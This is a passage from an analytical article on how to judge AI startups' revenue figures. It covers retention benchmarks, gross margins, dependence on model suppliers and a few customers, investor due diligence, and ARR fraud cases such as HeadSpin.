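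The sample has only about 200 AI-native companies, so dividing it further leaves small groups. When Poyar compared companies by size, with about 50 in each group, the best AI-native companies had twice the GRR and 2.5 times the NRR of those at an early stage. Poyar treats this as a rough indication and thinks selection explains some of it, since companies that lose customers quickly are less likely to grow large. The 40% median is therefore probably too low for a startup already near $100 million, though a large company selling $20 subscriptions may not do much better.

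Across all 3,500 companies, higher NRR went with faster growth, partly because growth by definition includes revenue from existing customers. Some early-stage startups grew by more than 200% a year with NRR below 40%. But among companies with low retention, three times as many were shrinking as were growing quickly.

### Should the first three months count?

Rodriguez and Immerman (2025) of a16z argue in *Retention Is All You Need* that the leading AI companies have a measurement problem more than a retention problem. Many people will pay $20 to try a product for a month, and these "AI tourists" leave early. At most of the companies in Rodriguez and Immerman's data, a cohort's revenue begins to level off around the third month. They would therefore measure retention by dividing a cohort's revenue in month twelve by its revenue in month three.

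For the cohort above, that is $57 divided by $60, or 95%. Measured from the first payment, retention is 57%. The 95% figure shows whether people who have found a use for the product keep paying for it, which helps in forecasting the company's later years. An investor paying a multiple of ARR also needs to know how much of the revenue from new customers remains after a year, which is the 57% figure, because the $40 that disappeared was part of the ARR the company announced.

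An investor can safely apply the higher rate to the revenue that remains in month three. If $100 million in ARR came entirely from customers who had just signed up, the investor should apply the 95% rate to $60 million. Applying it to the full $100 million would overstate next year's revenue from these customers by $38 million.

Real companies have a mix of new and older customers, and faster growth usually means a larger share of new ones. A company whose ARR has doubled in three months gets at least half of it from customers who joined or increased their spending in that time. Suppose $50 million of its $100 million comes from customers who have just signed up and the rest from customers past their third month. If both groups behave like the example cohort, about $75 million will be left after a year. A slower-growing company with the same product and ARR, but only older customers, would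 keep about $93 million. A dollar of ARR is therefore worth less at the faster-growing company, before counting any future sales.

Rodriguez and Immerman account for customers who leave early by dividing the total cost of winning customers by the number still paying in month three. If a company spends $60 on each of 100 new customers and 60 are still paying in month three, it has spent $100 for each one it kept.

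They also expect reported retention to improve as companies age, because older cohorts will make up more of the total. But at a constant growth rate, new customers make up the same share of revenue every year, so their early departures lower retention by just as much. Retention would therefore improve only as the growth that justified the price slowed.

Their most optimistic claim is that some AI companies could reach NRR of 150% with more than $500 million in ARR, as products improve and customers find more uses for them. They point to ChatGPT, where a cohort's usage falls at first and later rises as people return. They call this pattern rare, and the chart tracks website visits rather than payments. Their retention curves come from dozens of top-performing companies, so they show what success looks like but not how common it is. Like NRR, the curves also count increases in spending, which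 can hide customer departures.

### Consumers pay more and leave sooner

Phone apps provide the largest sample. RevenueCat, which manages subscriptions for app developers, reports that 6.1% of monthly subscriptions to AI apps completed every renewal in their first year, compared with 9.5% for other apps. For annual subscriptions, the figures were 21.1% and 30.7%. These rates count subscriptions, not revenue. They understate how many people stay, because a customer who switches from a monthly to an annual plan counts as lost.

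RevenueCat's (2026) yearly survey of the app market found that AI apps also earned 41% more from each paying customer in the first year, a median of $30.16 against $21.37 for other apps. They can therefore look better than competitors on early revenue and worse on retention. In the previous year's survey, AI apps had kept customers about as well as other apps, so retention in this market seems to have worsened while ChartMogul's figures were improving.

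RevenueCat then compared 3,519 AI apps with one another. The 30% with the best retention kept 10.9% of monthly subscriptions and 30.7% of annual ones, similar to the averages for non-AI apps. This shows that an AI app can keep its subscribers, but the comparison is between the best AI apps and average non-AI apps. Most of the difference between AI apps with high and low retention appeared at the first renewal, when 57.9% of monthly subscribers renewed at the high-retention apps and 30.2% at the low-retention ones.

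Apps with low retention were more likely to be new, to offer no free trial, to charge by the week and to cost more. RevenueCat observes that this looks like a way to turn a burst of attention into revenue quickly. Free trials and lower prices delay revenue, so a founder trying to set a growth record has a reason to avoid them. The data can't show that these choices caused customers to leave, since an app that people like can also more easily offer free trials and lower prices.

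The finding on price may not contradict ChartMogul's, where expensive products kept far more revenue, because even an expensive phone app is cheap by the standards of business software. A price above $250 a month usually means that the buyer is a company, and the kind of buyer probably explains more of ChartMogul's result than the price does.

### Businesses keep buying AI but change suppliers

The evidence from business customers is more favourable. *Introducing Beyond Benchmarks* (Floyd, 2025) presents a report based on a survey of more than 560 business software companies by the venture firm Emergence and the research firm Benchmarkit. According to SaaStr, AI-native companies in the survey had net revenue retention of 132%, compared with 108% for companies that had added AI to existing products.

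High Alpha's *Does It Pay to Be AI-Native?* found that median gross and net revenue retention were identical for companies with AI at the core of the product and those where it was a supporting feature. That is much better for AI companies than ChartMogul's result.

Meanwhile, the retention benchmark for ordinary software has fallen. In a later Benchmarkit survey of 342 business software and AI-native companies, median gross revenue retention (GRR) fell from 88% to 84% in 2025 (Rhomberg, 2026, *SaaS got more efficient in 2025. It also got more fragile*). The threshold for the top quarter fell from 95% to 91%, according to The SaaS CFO's *Your 88% GRR Benchmark Is Gone. The New Median Is 84%*. That article attributes the decline to customers comparing each renewal with what an AI tool could do, and to companies with fewer employees needing fewer user licences. A customer that cuts its staff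 by 15% may renew at 85% of the old price even if it is happy with the product.

The survey's results by pricing method are consistent with that explanation, though the survey didn't test it. Median NRR was 108% for companies that charge by usage and 98% for those that charge per user. If AI is the cause, AI startups are taking some of their revenue from older software companies, and they could lose it in turn to newer competitors.

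Payments data suggest this is a real risk. Ramp, which issues company cards, tracks what more than 50,000 US businesses buy. In April 2026, the share paying OpenAI fell by 2.9 percentage points to 32.3%, while the share paying Anthropic rose by 3.8 points to 34.4%, according to VentureBeat (2026). The share paying for any AI rose slightly, to 50.6%. Since the two companies' shares add up to 66.7%, at least 16% of businesses were paying both. By October, 56.8% were paying for AI, according to Ramp.

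So businesses as a group were not giving up on AI, but many had a second supplier they could use instead. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reports OpenAI's objection that its large corporate customers don't pay by credit card. Ramp's adoption figures also don't measure how much revenue a supplier keeps, because a business that cuts its spending by 90% still counts as a customer.

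Older card data do cover spending. Tunguz (2024) calculated from Ramp's early 2024 figures that popular AI suppliers had median NRR of 129%, about the same as the top quarter of software companies. Many businesses were then expanding their first AI purchases, so the figure may be a poor guide to how customers behave now that they can choose among several established products.

Customers can also leave long after a trial period ends. According to *The Sword of Damocles in Software* (Tunguz, 2026), GitHub Copilot was the first major AI coding tool and had 20 million users, but rapidly lost ground to Anthropic's Claude Code. Neither twelve-month measure would have shown investors the risk from a competitor that didn't exist yet.

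Switching is even quicker among developers who reach many companies' models through a single service, OpenRouter. Tunguz (2026) reports that by the fifth month, between under 10% and about 40% of the users in a cohort still use a given model, whereas software companies keep roughly 90% of their customers over that period. These developers can change models with very little work, so this is close to a worst case for retention. A product that holds a customer's documents and connects to its other systems is harder to replace.

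Stripe is more optimistic. In its *Inside the AI economy* (2026), Maia Josebachvili, who leads Stripe's sales to AI companies, said that the top buyers using Link, Stripe's payment service, spend $371 a month on AI, up from $140 a year earlier. Josebachvili concludes that people treat AI as a utility they can't live without. But this year's top buyers may not be the same people as last year's, and spending by the heaviest users can rise while many others cancel.

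### Why the figures disagree

Some of the disagreement is unrelated to AI. ChartMogul's median NRR for ordinary business software is 82%. Benchmarkit's median for its business software sample, which includes some AI companies, is 102%, according to Aleph's *What's a good net revenue retention (NRR) rate?* (2026). Because medians for two samples of mostly similar businesses can differ by 20 points, an investor shouldn't compare an AI company's retention figure from one source with a software benchmark from the other.

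Company size is one likely cause. ChartMogul's figures include companies with as little as $250,000 in ARR, and small companies tend to have smaller customers who cancel more easily. ChartMogul also collects its data automatically, while companies choose whether to answer a survey. Companies with poor retention may be less willing to reply, or may not have calculated their retention.

Contract length matters at least as much. An annual subscriber has one chance to leave in a year, compared with twelve for a monthly subscriber. Among non-AI apps in RevenueCat's data, annual subscriptions were more than three times as likely as monthly ones to last the year. The difference between AI and non-AI apps on the same plan was much smaller. In ChartMogul's data, median net revenue retention was 10 to 20 percentage points higher for annual plans. Part of that gap exists because more committed customers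 choose annual plans, so a startup can't expect the same gain from moving everyone to them.

Similar businesses can also look very different depending on whether they report gross or net retention. Suppose ten customers each pay $100,000 a year. Four leave, four pay the same and two raise their spending to $460,000 each. NRR is 132%, the figure Emergence found for AI-native companies, but GRR is only 60%. The company has grown, but it now depends on two customers for about 70% of its revenue.

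Together, the samples suggest that a startup selling large contracts to businesses can plausibly keep 70% or more of its revenue each year, while one selling cheap monthly subscriptions may keep less than a quarter. These averages are a poor substitute for a company's own cohort data, especially if the company sells to both consumers and businesses.

### What yearly contracts hide

A startup that sells yearly contracts may have no useful cohorts to show. Suppose it has $5 million in ARR after six months, $20 million after twelve and $100 million after eighteen. If it raises money then, only the contracts from its first six months have come up for renewal. Those customers account for at most 5% of its ARR, unless they have since increased their spending, so losing all of them would barely change the total. Even if they all renewed, the investor would still know little about the other 95%,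 since the earliest buyers are often the most enthusiastic.

Poyar made a similar point in Gainsight's *Why $100M AI Companies Are Failing at Renewals?*, a podcast from a company that sells customer-retention software. Founders boast of reaching $10 million in a month or $20 million in two, when none of their customers has yet had to decide whether to renew. A contract with an early exit would show sooner whether customers stay. Poyar's study mentions contracts in which 70 to 80% of customers use a three-month exit.

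Many customers decide not to renew long before their contract ends. In RevenueCat's 2026 survey, which covers apps of all kinds, about 72% of annual subscribers cancelled during the first year, and 35% of those cancellations came in the first month. That means about a quarter of all annual subscribers cancelled in their first month. Unless the company subtracts them, they stay in its ARR for another eleven months.

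Business customers can lose interest just as early. On the same podcast, Cassie Young of Primary Venture Partners described calling customers that AI startups had named while fundraising. Young said that about nine times out of ten, the customer had tried the product and wasn't going to keep using it. This is one investor's recollection of calls about sales and marketing tools, a field with many similar products, so the proportion may not hold elsewhere. Retention figures can hide this loss of interest, because a customer with a yearly contract can stop using a product in March and still count as fully retained in December. Rodriguez and Immerman warn founders that this can create a false sense of security, and suggest tracking how much these customers use the product, since usage can fall months before revenue does.

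## What does the revenue cost, and who pays it?

An AI company can lose money even on a customer who renews every year. Traditional software costs little to run, so a customer who uses it twice as much adds almost nothing to the seller's bills. An AI product runs a model each time someone uses it, and the seller pays for the computing or, more often, pays a model supplier such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

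Suppose 100 people each pay $20 a month for an AI coding tool. Ninety of them each use $8 worth of computing a month, and the other ten each use $150 worth. The company collects $2,000 and spends $2,220 on computing, so its gross margin is minus 11%. Without the ten heaviest users, it would be 60%. Those ten probably value the product most and are the least likely to cancel, so a company can have good retention and a poor margin.

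### The price of a dollar of gross profit

Gross profit, which is revenue times gross margin, must cover research, sales and every other expense before shareholders earn anything. Software companies usually keep 70 to 80% of revenue as gross profit, according to *Cursor's Popularity Has Come at a Cost* (Dotan, 2025).

A $5 billion valuation for a company with $100 million in ARR is 50 times revenue at any gross margin, but the multiple of gross profit is much higher when the margin is low.

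| Gross margin | Gross profit on $100 million | $5 billion as a multiple of gross profit | Valuation at 67 times gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $25 million | 200 | $1.7 billion |
| 45% | $45 million | 111 | $3 billion |
| 60% | $60 million | 83 | $4 billion |
| 75% | $75 million | 67 | $5 billion |

Investors who pay 200 times gross profit are usually betting that the margin will rise. If it doesn't, an exit multiple of 10 times revenue is too high, because that figure was based on 40 cents of EBITDA per dollar of revenue. A company with a 25% gross margin can't earn more than 25 cents of EBITDA per dollar, even if it has no other costs. At the same multiple of EBITDA, it would sell for at most 6.25 times revenue, which lowers the price an investor can justify today by at least 37.5%.

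### What AI companies keep

In Bessemer's study, the ten fastest-growing companies, called supernovas, had average gross margins of about 25%, compared with 60% for the slower-growing shooting stars. Dholakia and colleagues add that margins among the supernovas are often negative. The 25% average could therefore combine two very different groups, such as five companies at minus 10% and five at 60%.

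ICONIQ's *2026 State of AI Report* (2026) covers more companies, drawing on more than 300 executives at software companies that build AI products. They put gross margins at 45% in 2025 and projected 53% for 2026 and 59% for 2027. AI products brought in only 32% of these companies' revenue in 2025, so many of them are probably established software firms rather than startups racing to $100 million. The 2026 and 2027 figures are also forecasts by executives with an interest in higher margins.

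PitchBook's *SaaS Is Dead, Long Live SaS* (2026) recommends that lenders to software companies include loan terms that take effect when gross margin falls below 60%, so even the forecast would not satisfy a cautious lender.

Cursor has the best-documented margins of the very fast growers. Dotan reported in August 2025 that they were negative, mainly because some individual developers on fixed subscriptions used far more computing than they paid for. According to The Information, the margin was minus 23% in the quarter that ended in January 2026, meaning Cursor spent $123 for every $100 customers paid. The Next Web (2026) reported that by April Cursor was making a slight gross profit and businesses accounted for about 60% of its revenue.

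The customer mix may explain part of that improvement. The Decoder, citing Forbes, reports that Cursor's business plans are profitable while its consumer subscriptions lose money. Suppose the margin is 25% on business plans and minus 35% on consumer plans. If businesses bring in 40% of revenue, the company's overall margin is minus 11%. If they bring in 60%, it is plus 1%, although neither plan has become cheaper to run. An investor should therefore ask for the margin on each plan separately.

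Companies also have some choice in what they count as a direct cost. The Information reports that some startups, including Cursor, record part of their model costs as marketing. A company with $100 million in revenue and $80 million in model costs has a gross margin of 20%. If it moves $30 million of those costs to marketing, its gross margin rises to 50% but its loss stays the same. This is defensible if the $30 million covered usage by free users who might later pay, but it makes margins hard to compare between companies.

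### What could raise the margin?

The simplest way to cut costs is to use an expensive model only when a task needs one. Suppose a company charges 12 cents per request and pays 10 cents to run the best model or 1 cent to run a small one. If it always uses the best model, its gross margin is 17%. If it sends 70% of requests to the small one, the average cost falls to 3.7 cents and the margin rises to 69%. ICONIQ's survey *2026 State of AI* (January 2026) found that many companies already send most of their work to smaller or specially trained models.

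A startup can also build its own model. Cursor based its Composer models on Kimi, a freely available model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Composer 2.5 came third in several independent coding tests, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and cost less to run than most comparable models, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

Training a model is expensive too, but companies generally record that cost as research, which gross margin leaves out. OpenAI is an extreme case. Fortune (2026) reports that the company had $13.07 billion in revenue in 2025 and a cost of revenue of $7.5 billion, which is a gross margin of 43%, up from 28% the year before. OpenAI also spent $19.18 billion on research and development and lost $21 billion. A startup that replaces a supplier's model with its own can therefore report a much better gross margin while its total costs fall very little.

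The other option is to charge heavy users more. In ICONIQ's later survey, 42% of companies charged by usage, up from 35% six months earlier, and 23% charged by results, up from 18%. Cursor's business plans combine a fee per user with usage charges, which helps explain their better margins. Usage pricing protects the margin, but it gives customers a reason to use the product less or look for a cheaper one.

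### What keeps costs high?

Falling model prices help startups less if customers always want the newest model. Cursor offered OpenAI's GPT-5 on the day it came out, and the app builder Lovable added Anthropic's Opus 5.5 in September 2026. A startup that kept using last year's model would pay less per request, but it could lose customers to a competitor with a better one.

Customers also use the products more. *Cursor's 18-Month Data Shows Vibe Coding's Real State* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that the average code change developers proposed was 2.5 times as long as a year earlier. The top 1% of users produced 46 times as much code as the median user. If the cost of each request halves but a subscriber on a fixed price makes 2.5 times as many requests, serving that subscriber costs 25% more.

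AI agents make these costs harder to predict because they repeat steps when something goes wrong. One company told ICONIQ that it had budgeted 10 cents for each run of an automated task and paid more than $1.50. ICONIQ also found that as a product grows, model costs take up a larger share of spending and staff costs a smaller share. Two thirds of the companies said their cost per request had fallen, but total costs still rise if the number of requests grows faster than the cost of each one falls.

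Cursor's most difficult problem was that Anthropic, its main supplier, became its main competitor. In Cursor's early days, it accounted for 40 to 50% of Anthropic's revenue, according to an employee cited in 鲍 (Bao)'s *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*. Anthropic then released its own coding tool, Claude Code, after privately telling Cursor's managers that it was more of a research project. By February 2026, Claude Code had annualized revenue of $2.5 billion, about $500 million more than Cursor.

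A supplier can undercut its customers because it doesn't pay its own list price. OpenAI's gross margin across its whole business was 43% in 2025. If a supplier earns that margin on its models, it spends $57 to provide computing that it sells to a startup for $100. If each then uses that amount of computing to make a product it sells for $100, the supplier makes a gross profit of $43 and the startup makes nothing.

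Some suppliers may also sell competing products at a loss. A $200 monthly subscription to Anthropic's Claude Code could use up to $5,000 worth of computing, The Decoder reports, though most subscribers presumably use much less. Cursor paid open-market rates for its models, according to Futurum's *Why SpaceX-Cursor Works for Both*, so it would have lost far more than Anthropic on such a heavy user. Suppliers can also refuse to sell, as Anthropic had earlier done when it cut off Windsurf, another coding startup, while Windsurf was in talks to be bought.

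### Revenue from a few laboratories

Mercor's experts, who include lawyers and doctors, judge and improve AI models' answers. In the first half of 2026 the company had $614 million in gross revenue, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to documents seen by The Information. About 91% came from companies that build large general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the remaining $55 million or so came from all its other customers.

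Mercor pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to the experts. Its gross margin was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), which draws on the same documents. The company expects the margin to reach 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030.

With so few customers, a perfect retention record is weak evidence. If a company has five equal customers, each with a 15% chance of leaving in any year, there is a 44% chance that all five stay and the company reports GRR of 100%. A company with 500 similar customers would report close to 85%. Customers in the same industry may also leave at the same time for the same reason. For example, some researchers think AI models could learn certain tasks by practising in simulated software instead of relying on human experts, which would reduce demand from every laboratory at once.

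Mercor has already lost one large customer without shrinking. Meta suspended its work with the company after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July. Sacra, which estimates private companies' finances, puts Mercor's annualized gross revenue at $760 million at the end of 2025, $2 billion in June 2026 and $3 billion in October. The other laboratories were increasing their spending fast enough to make up for Meta. Mercor would find such a loss much harder to absorb if they were cutting back.

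Mercor is trying to broaden its business. In November 2026 it raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation, and its chief executive wrote in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that it would sell the same services to large companies outside the laboratories. Mercor forecasts that model developers will provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030. If their spending stays the same, revenue from other customers would have to grow about 20-fold. The share would also fall if the laboratories bought less, but Mercor would lose those sales. Mercor is also looking for customers in Asia, including Chinese model developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Selling to those developers would make it less dependent on US laboratories, but not on laboratories overall.

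Investors seem to have taken some of this into account. At $20 billion, Mercor is worth about 7 times Sacra's October revenue figure, or 20 times gross profit at a 33% margin. Harvey was valued at 39 times ARR at about the same time, although Mercor was growing much faster.

OOAK, a Paris startup, announced in December 2026 that it had passed a $100 million revenue run rate after raising only $3.7 million. It licenses other companies' emails, documents and project records and turns them into exercises for training AI agents. The demand comes from leading US AI laboratories, which OOAK declined to name (Dina, 2026, *Paris startup OOAK passes a $100m revenue run rate*).

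OOAK's growth is a better signal than most because the startup had only $3.7 million. It can't have reached $100 million in annualized revenue by selling at a large loss, so its customers must want the product. OOAK also says it makes a profit on every deal. It typically pays $50,000 to $1 million for each set of records, and about 70 companies have signed up.

How long the revenue will last is much less certain. OOAK based its run rate on two months of revenue, so it needed only about $17 million in sales to reach $100 million. A laboratory that has trained its agents on one company's records may have little reason to pay for them again. OOAK would then need a steady supply of new records just to keep its revenue level, and it aims to have 200 partner companies by June 2027. It also has few possible buyers, and any of them could collect such records itself.

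### Customers, suppliers and investors at once

Many AI companies buy from, sell to and invest in one another. OpenAI was an early investor in Cursor, supplied it with models and competed with it. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, was a Cursor customer and planned to invest in it, according to Bloomberg's *Cursor In Talks to Raise $2 Billion at Over $50 Billion Value* (2026). Cursor bought computing from the AI companies CoreWeave, Fireworks AI, Together AI and Baseten, according to ABI Research.

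A supplier can afford to pay more for a startup's shares than other investors can. Suppose it invests $50 million in a startup that spends all of it on the supplier's models. At a 40% gross margin, the supplier earns back $20 million, so the shares cost it a net $30 million. It could pay two thirds more per share than an investor who sells the startup nothing and get the same return. This advantage comes only from sales the supplier wouldn't have made without investing, but it makes a supplier's investment weaker evidence of what the startup is worth.

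These connections also spread losses. Suppose a startup has $100 million in ARR, including $40 million from other startups that pay with investors' money. If investors stop funding those customers and they halve their spending, the startup loses $20 million in ARR even though its product is as good as before. It will then probably spend less with its own suppliers. Suppliers can also lose business after a takeover. ABI Research warned that Cursor's smaller computing suppliers could lose its business when SpaceX, which has its own data centres, bought the company.

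Sales between AI companies can be sound, since a coding startup needs computing power and a chipmaker can use coding tools. An investor can ask what share of a startup's revenue comes from its shareholders and suppliers, and what share from customers that could pay out of their profits.

### Can early losses buy a lasting position?

Investors who back companies with thin margins argue that the companies will keep their customers after the losses end. Bennett and colleagues describe the supernovas as "often trading distribution for profit in the short term", and suggest that their high revenue per employee could make them very efficient later. The figures partly support this. At a 25% margin, the supernovas' $1.13 million in ARR per employee leaves about $283,000 in gross profit, compared with about $98,000 for the shooting stars, which have a 60% margin on $164,000. But each figure multiplies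 two averages, and a supernova with a negative margin has no gross profit.

Cursor could also afford to wait. In August 2025 it had around $1 billion in cash and was using up less than $10 million a month, according to Dotan, so its cash would have lasted more than eight years at that rate.

The investor Mark Cuban argues that app builders such as Lovable and Replit can outlast the AI laboratories if they control the customer's whole workflow as well as the code (Constantin, 2026, *Mark Cuban*). A team that plans, tests and runs its software in one product has more to lose by switching than a team that only writes code there.

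SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026 at a value of $60 billion, paid entirely in shares (Nordqvist, 2026, *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*). Sacra calculates that this was 15 times annualized revenue. If Cursor's gross margin was 5%, the price was 300 times gross profit. PitchBook asked in *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026) whether SpaceX would do better to spend its capital on rockets and satellites. Investors who had accepted Cursor's losses did very well. But SpaceX also wanted Cursor's records of how developers edit code, which it could use to train its own models, so the sale doesn't show that Cursor could have made good profits on its own.

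Whether a startup recovers its early losses depends heavily on retention. Suppose it loses $20 in the first year on a customer who pays $100, then earns a 50% gross margin on whatever revenue remains. If it keeps 70% of its revenue each year, as ChartMogul found for AI products above $250 a month, the later years bring in about $117 in gross profit. If it keeps 23%, the rate for products under $50 a month, they bring in about $15, which is less than the $20 it lost.

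The calculation assumes that customers will accept the changes that raise the margin, such as higher prices or cheaper models. The best evidence for the investors' case would therefore be a startup that has already made such a change and can show that the same customers stayed and became profitable. A higher average margin is less convincing, because the average can also rise when the heaviest users leave or when business customers make up more of the total.

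## How do investors check the figures, and what happens when they are false?

Before buying shares, a venture firm can ask a startup for its contracts, bills and bank statements, which outsiders never see. Investors call this check due diligence. An audit is a poor substitute because auditors examine recognized revenue and normally don't check ARR.

### From the contract to the bank account

A careful investor starts with a list of every customer in the ARR figure and the amount each contributes, then looks for each customer's signed contract, invoices and payments that reached the company's bank account. A customer with a $1.2 million yearly contract, billed monthly, should have paid $600,000 after six months. If only $200,000 has arrived, the customer may be paying late, disputing the bill or not using the product.

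Bank records are the strongest evidence because the founder doesn't write them. The investor should get them directly from the bank or payment company, since a founder can alter a copy.

Investors can then check the product's usage records to see which customers are using it. TechCrunch's *How VCs and founders use inflated ‘ARR’ to crown AI startups* (2026) reports that several investors knew of at least one prominent startup that had announced more than $100 million in ARR when only a fraction came from paying customers. The rest came from contracts for products that customers had not yet deployed.

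The investor next checks the exit clauses. They add up how much ARR customers could cancel within three, six and twelve months, and count how many earlier customers used such a clause. Rebuilding the cohorts from raw billing data also helps, because a founder's chart may start in a favourable month or show only net retention.

Pilot conversion rates need similar care. Suppose a startup began 40 pilots in the past year. Twelve became contracts, eight ended and 20 are still running. The founder can report that 60% of completed pilots converted. But of the 25 pilots that began more than six months ago, only nine, or 36%, have become contracts, because the startup keeps extending the ones that are going badly. At that rate, about $2 million of the $6 million in pilots that the invented company included in its ARR would become contracts.

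Investors can call customers to help explain what the records show. Rebecca Lynn of Canvas Ventures told Garfinkle that investors need to find the end users and understand how they use the product. Investors should choose whom to call from the billing records and look up the contact details independently. Fittes (2024) reported that prosecutors allege the founder of AllHere, an AI startup that sold to schools, faked emails from a financial consultant while misleading investors about revenue and customers.

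The last step is to recompute gross margin from the suppliers' bills, including any model costs that the company records as marketing.

### Which usage will last?

Usage charges are the hardest part of the figure to judge because there may be no contract to read. In *Your AI Revenue is Not Recurrent*, an article published by Intel's venture arm, Araki suggests that startups sort usage by whether customers have committed to it, whether they use the product in daily operations or in an experiment, and whether their spending is stable or volatile. The startup then measures how much of each kind continues.

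In Araki's example, a young startup has $1.4 million in monthly revenue, or $16.8 million a year. At 15 times annual revenue, it would be worth $252 million. But only $0.4 million a month comes from customers who use the product in their operations, and the other $1 million comes from experiments. Araki values the operational revenue at 15 times and the experimental revenue at 5 times, which lowers the total to $132 million.

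The multiple of 5 may still be too high. Araki cites common estimates that 70 to 85% of AI projects fail. If 15 to 30% of the experimental revenue lasts, its multiple should be about 2 to 4.5, which values the startup at between $99 million and $126 million. But a customer whose experiment succeeds may spend far more afterwards. Intel's venture arm also buys shares in startups, so it benefits from lower prices.

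Sorting revenue by type matters more when the valuation is high. At $4 billion, the company that could report ARR of either $48 million or $100 million is valued at 83 times the lower figure or 40 times the higher one. If some of its usage, pilots and signed contracts produce revenue, bringing the next year's total to $72 million, the valuation is 56 times that total.

### Why investors check less than they could

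At a Series A round, some of the evidence investors need doesn't exist yet. According to Moore and Andrusko, a16z often has no more than 12 months of usage and retention data at that stage. The median business startup in their sample raised its Series A nine months after its first revenue, before any yearly contract was due for renewal.

Checking also takes time. In the survey by Gompers and colleagues, a formal investigation took 118 hours on average, or about three weeks of full-time work for one person. A founder with several offers may want an answer within days. The investor can match the largest contracts to bank payments in that time, but probably can't rebuild every cohort and call dozens of customers.

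Venture investors have no duty to audit a startup, and Garfinkle says their checks are more often "a game played with trust" than even an informal audit. Palazzolo, who covers AI startups for The Information, wrote in *AI Startups' Revenue Disclosures Get Worse* that the figures founders give investors seem to be getting murkier.

An investor who fears losing the deal can rationally skip checking the figures. Suppose a $20 million investment earns $15 million on average if the figures are honest and loses everything if they are false. With a 3% chance of false figures, a perfect check saves $0.6 million on average. If asking for it carries more than about a 4% chance that the founder picks another investor, the investor earns more on average by skipping it. With a 20% chance of false figures, the investor should accept up to a 33% risk of losing the deal. So investors check least when they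 believe fraud is rare, which makes fraud easier.

A new investor can't safely assume that earlier investors have checked the figures. A former employee of one startup told TechCrunch that the company had counted at least one large, year-long free pilot as ARR. Its board, which included a partner from a large venture fund, knew this and knew that the customer could cancel before paying in full. Existing investors gain when the next investor pays a higher price for shares, so they have little reason to correct an inflated figure.

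### Terms for an investor who is unsure

An investor who can't finish checking the figures can ask the company to promise in the contract that its ARR, as the contract defines it, is at least a certain amount. If that turns out to be false, the investor may be able to claim damages without proving that the founder lied. But the claim is usually against the company, which may have spent the money by then.

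Investors can limit their losses by paying in stages. Suppose an investor agrees to put $100 million into the invented company at a $4 billion valuation. The investor could pay $40 million now and the other $60 million in nine months if live subscriptions have grown from $48 million to $60 million a year by then. If they haven't, the investor has risked only $40 million.

Preferred shares usually give investors the right to be paid first in a sale, so an inflated ARR figure is less dangerous for them than for employees, who usually hold common shares. But founders with several offers can refuse extra conditions, so competition among investors leaves less time to check the figures and also makes staged payments harder to get.

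### When is a false figure fraud?

ARR has no legal definition, and US agencies have described it differently. In its complaint against the founder of the software startup HeadSpin, the SEC (2021) called ARR the total yearly revenue expected from committed customers with signed contracts. In the criminal case against the same founder, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Start-Up Founder Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* described it as the current rate of subscription revenue, scaled up to a year. The invented company's $15 million in signed contracts that are not yet live could count under the first description but not the second.

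US securities law covers share sales by private companies as well as listed ones. It prohibits false statements or misleading omissions about facts that matter to investors. The main antifraud rule applies only if the seller knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. Part of another law, which the SEC used against HeadSpin's founder, doesn't require this, so carelessness can also lead to a civil case.

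Suppose the invented company raises money on its $100 million figure. If it shows investors how it reached that total, its definition is loose but it hasn't deceived them. If the founder knows that only $48 million comes from live subscriptions but tells investors that all $100 million does, that is probably fraud. If an employee forgot to remove a customer who cancelled last week, that is an honest error, and the company should correct it. Honest errors should sometimes make ARR too low, so a series of mistakes that all raise it is suspicious.

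The hardest case is a founder who announces $100 million in revenue without saying how it was counted. Investors may assume the narrow definition, while the founder may believe that everyone uses the wide one. Loose counting is common enough to make that belief plausible, so intent to deceive is harder to prove.

### HeadSpin

HeadSpin sold tools for testing mobile apps. Its founder and chief executive, Manish Lachwani, controlled the spreadsheet that tracked ARR. Lachwani told investors that ARR was more than $33 million in mid-2018 and $54 million in 2019, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Start-Up Founder Pleads Guilty To Securities Fraud For Overstating Revenue*. He told them it would reach about $80 million by the end of 2019. The company later found that ARR was closer to $10 million.

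The SEC's complaint compares several of the claimed amounts with what customers paid.

| Customer | Yearly amount claimed | What the customer paid |
|---|---|---|
| A reseller | About $1 million | About $500,000 over two years |
| A ride-share company | $1.44 million | $720,000, once |
| Another reseller | Over $10 million | About $1.4 million over two years |

The first reseller had signed a non-binding agreement that capped its purchases at $1.215 million over two years. It owed nothing until it placed an order and HeadSpin sent an invoice. For the ride-share company, Lachwani created a fake invoice for the missing $720,000 and two more for a renewal that never happened. An investor who compared the spreadsheet with the invoices might therefore have found nothing wrong, but bank records would have shown that the payments were missing.

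In May 2019, one investor came close to discovering the false figures when it noticed tens of millions of dollars in "unbilled revenue" in HeadSpin's accounts and asked why the company wasn't billing its customers. Lachwani replied that customers often used the product for several months before they received a bill. The investor then bought about $2.5 million of Lachwani's own shares, and Lachwani later raised the amounts on several real invoices to make the unbilled total smaller. The board had been asking him to hire a chief financial officer since late 2017, but he kept refusing.

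HeadSpin's valuation rose from about $500 million in autumn 2018 to $1.1 billion a year later. Investors thought they were paying about 14 times the ARR expected at the end of the year, but the price was 110 times the real figure. The fraud came to light in March 2020, when the board learned of concerns about the figures and began an investigation. Lachwani had to resign that May. HeadSpin cut its valuation to $300 million and returned about 70% of the money investors had put into its last two rounds.

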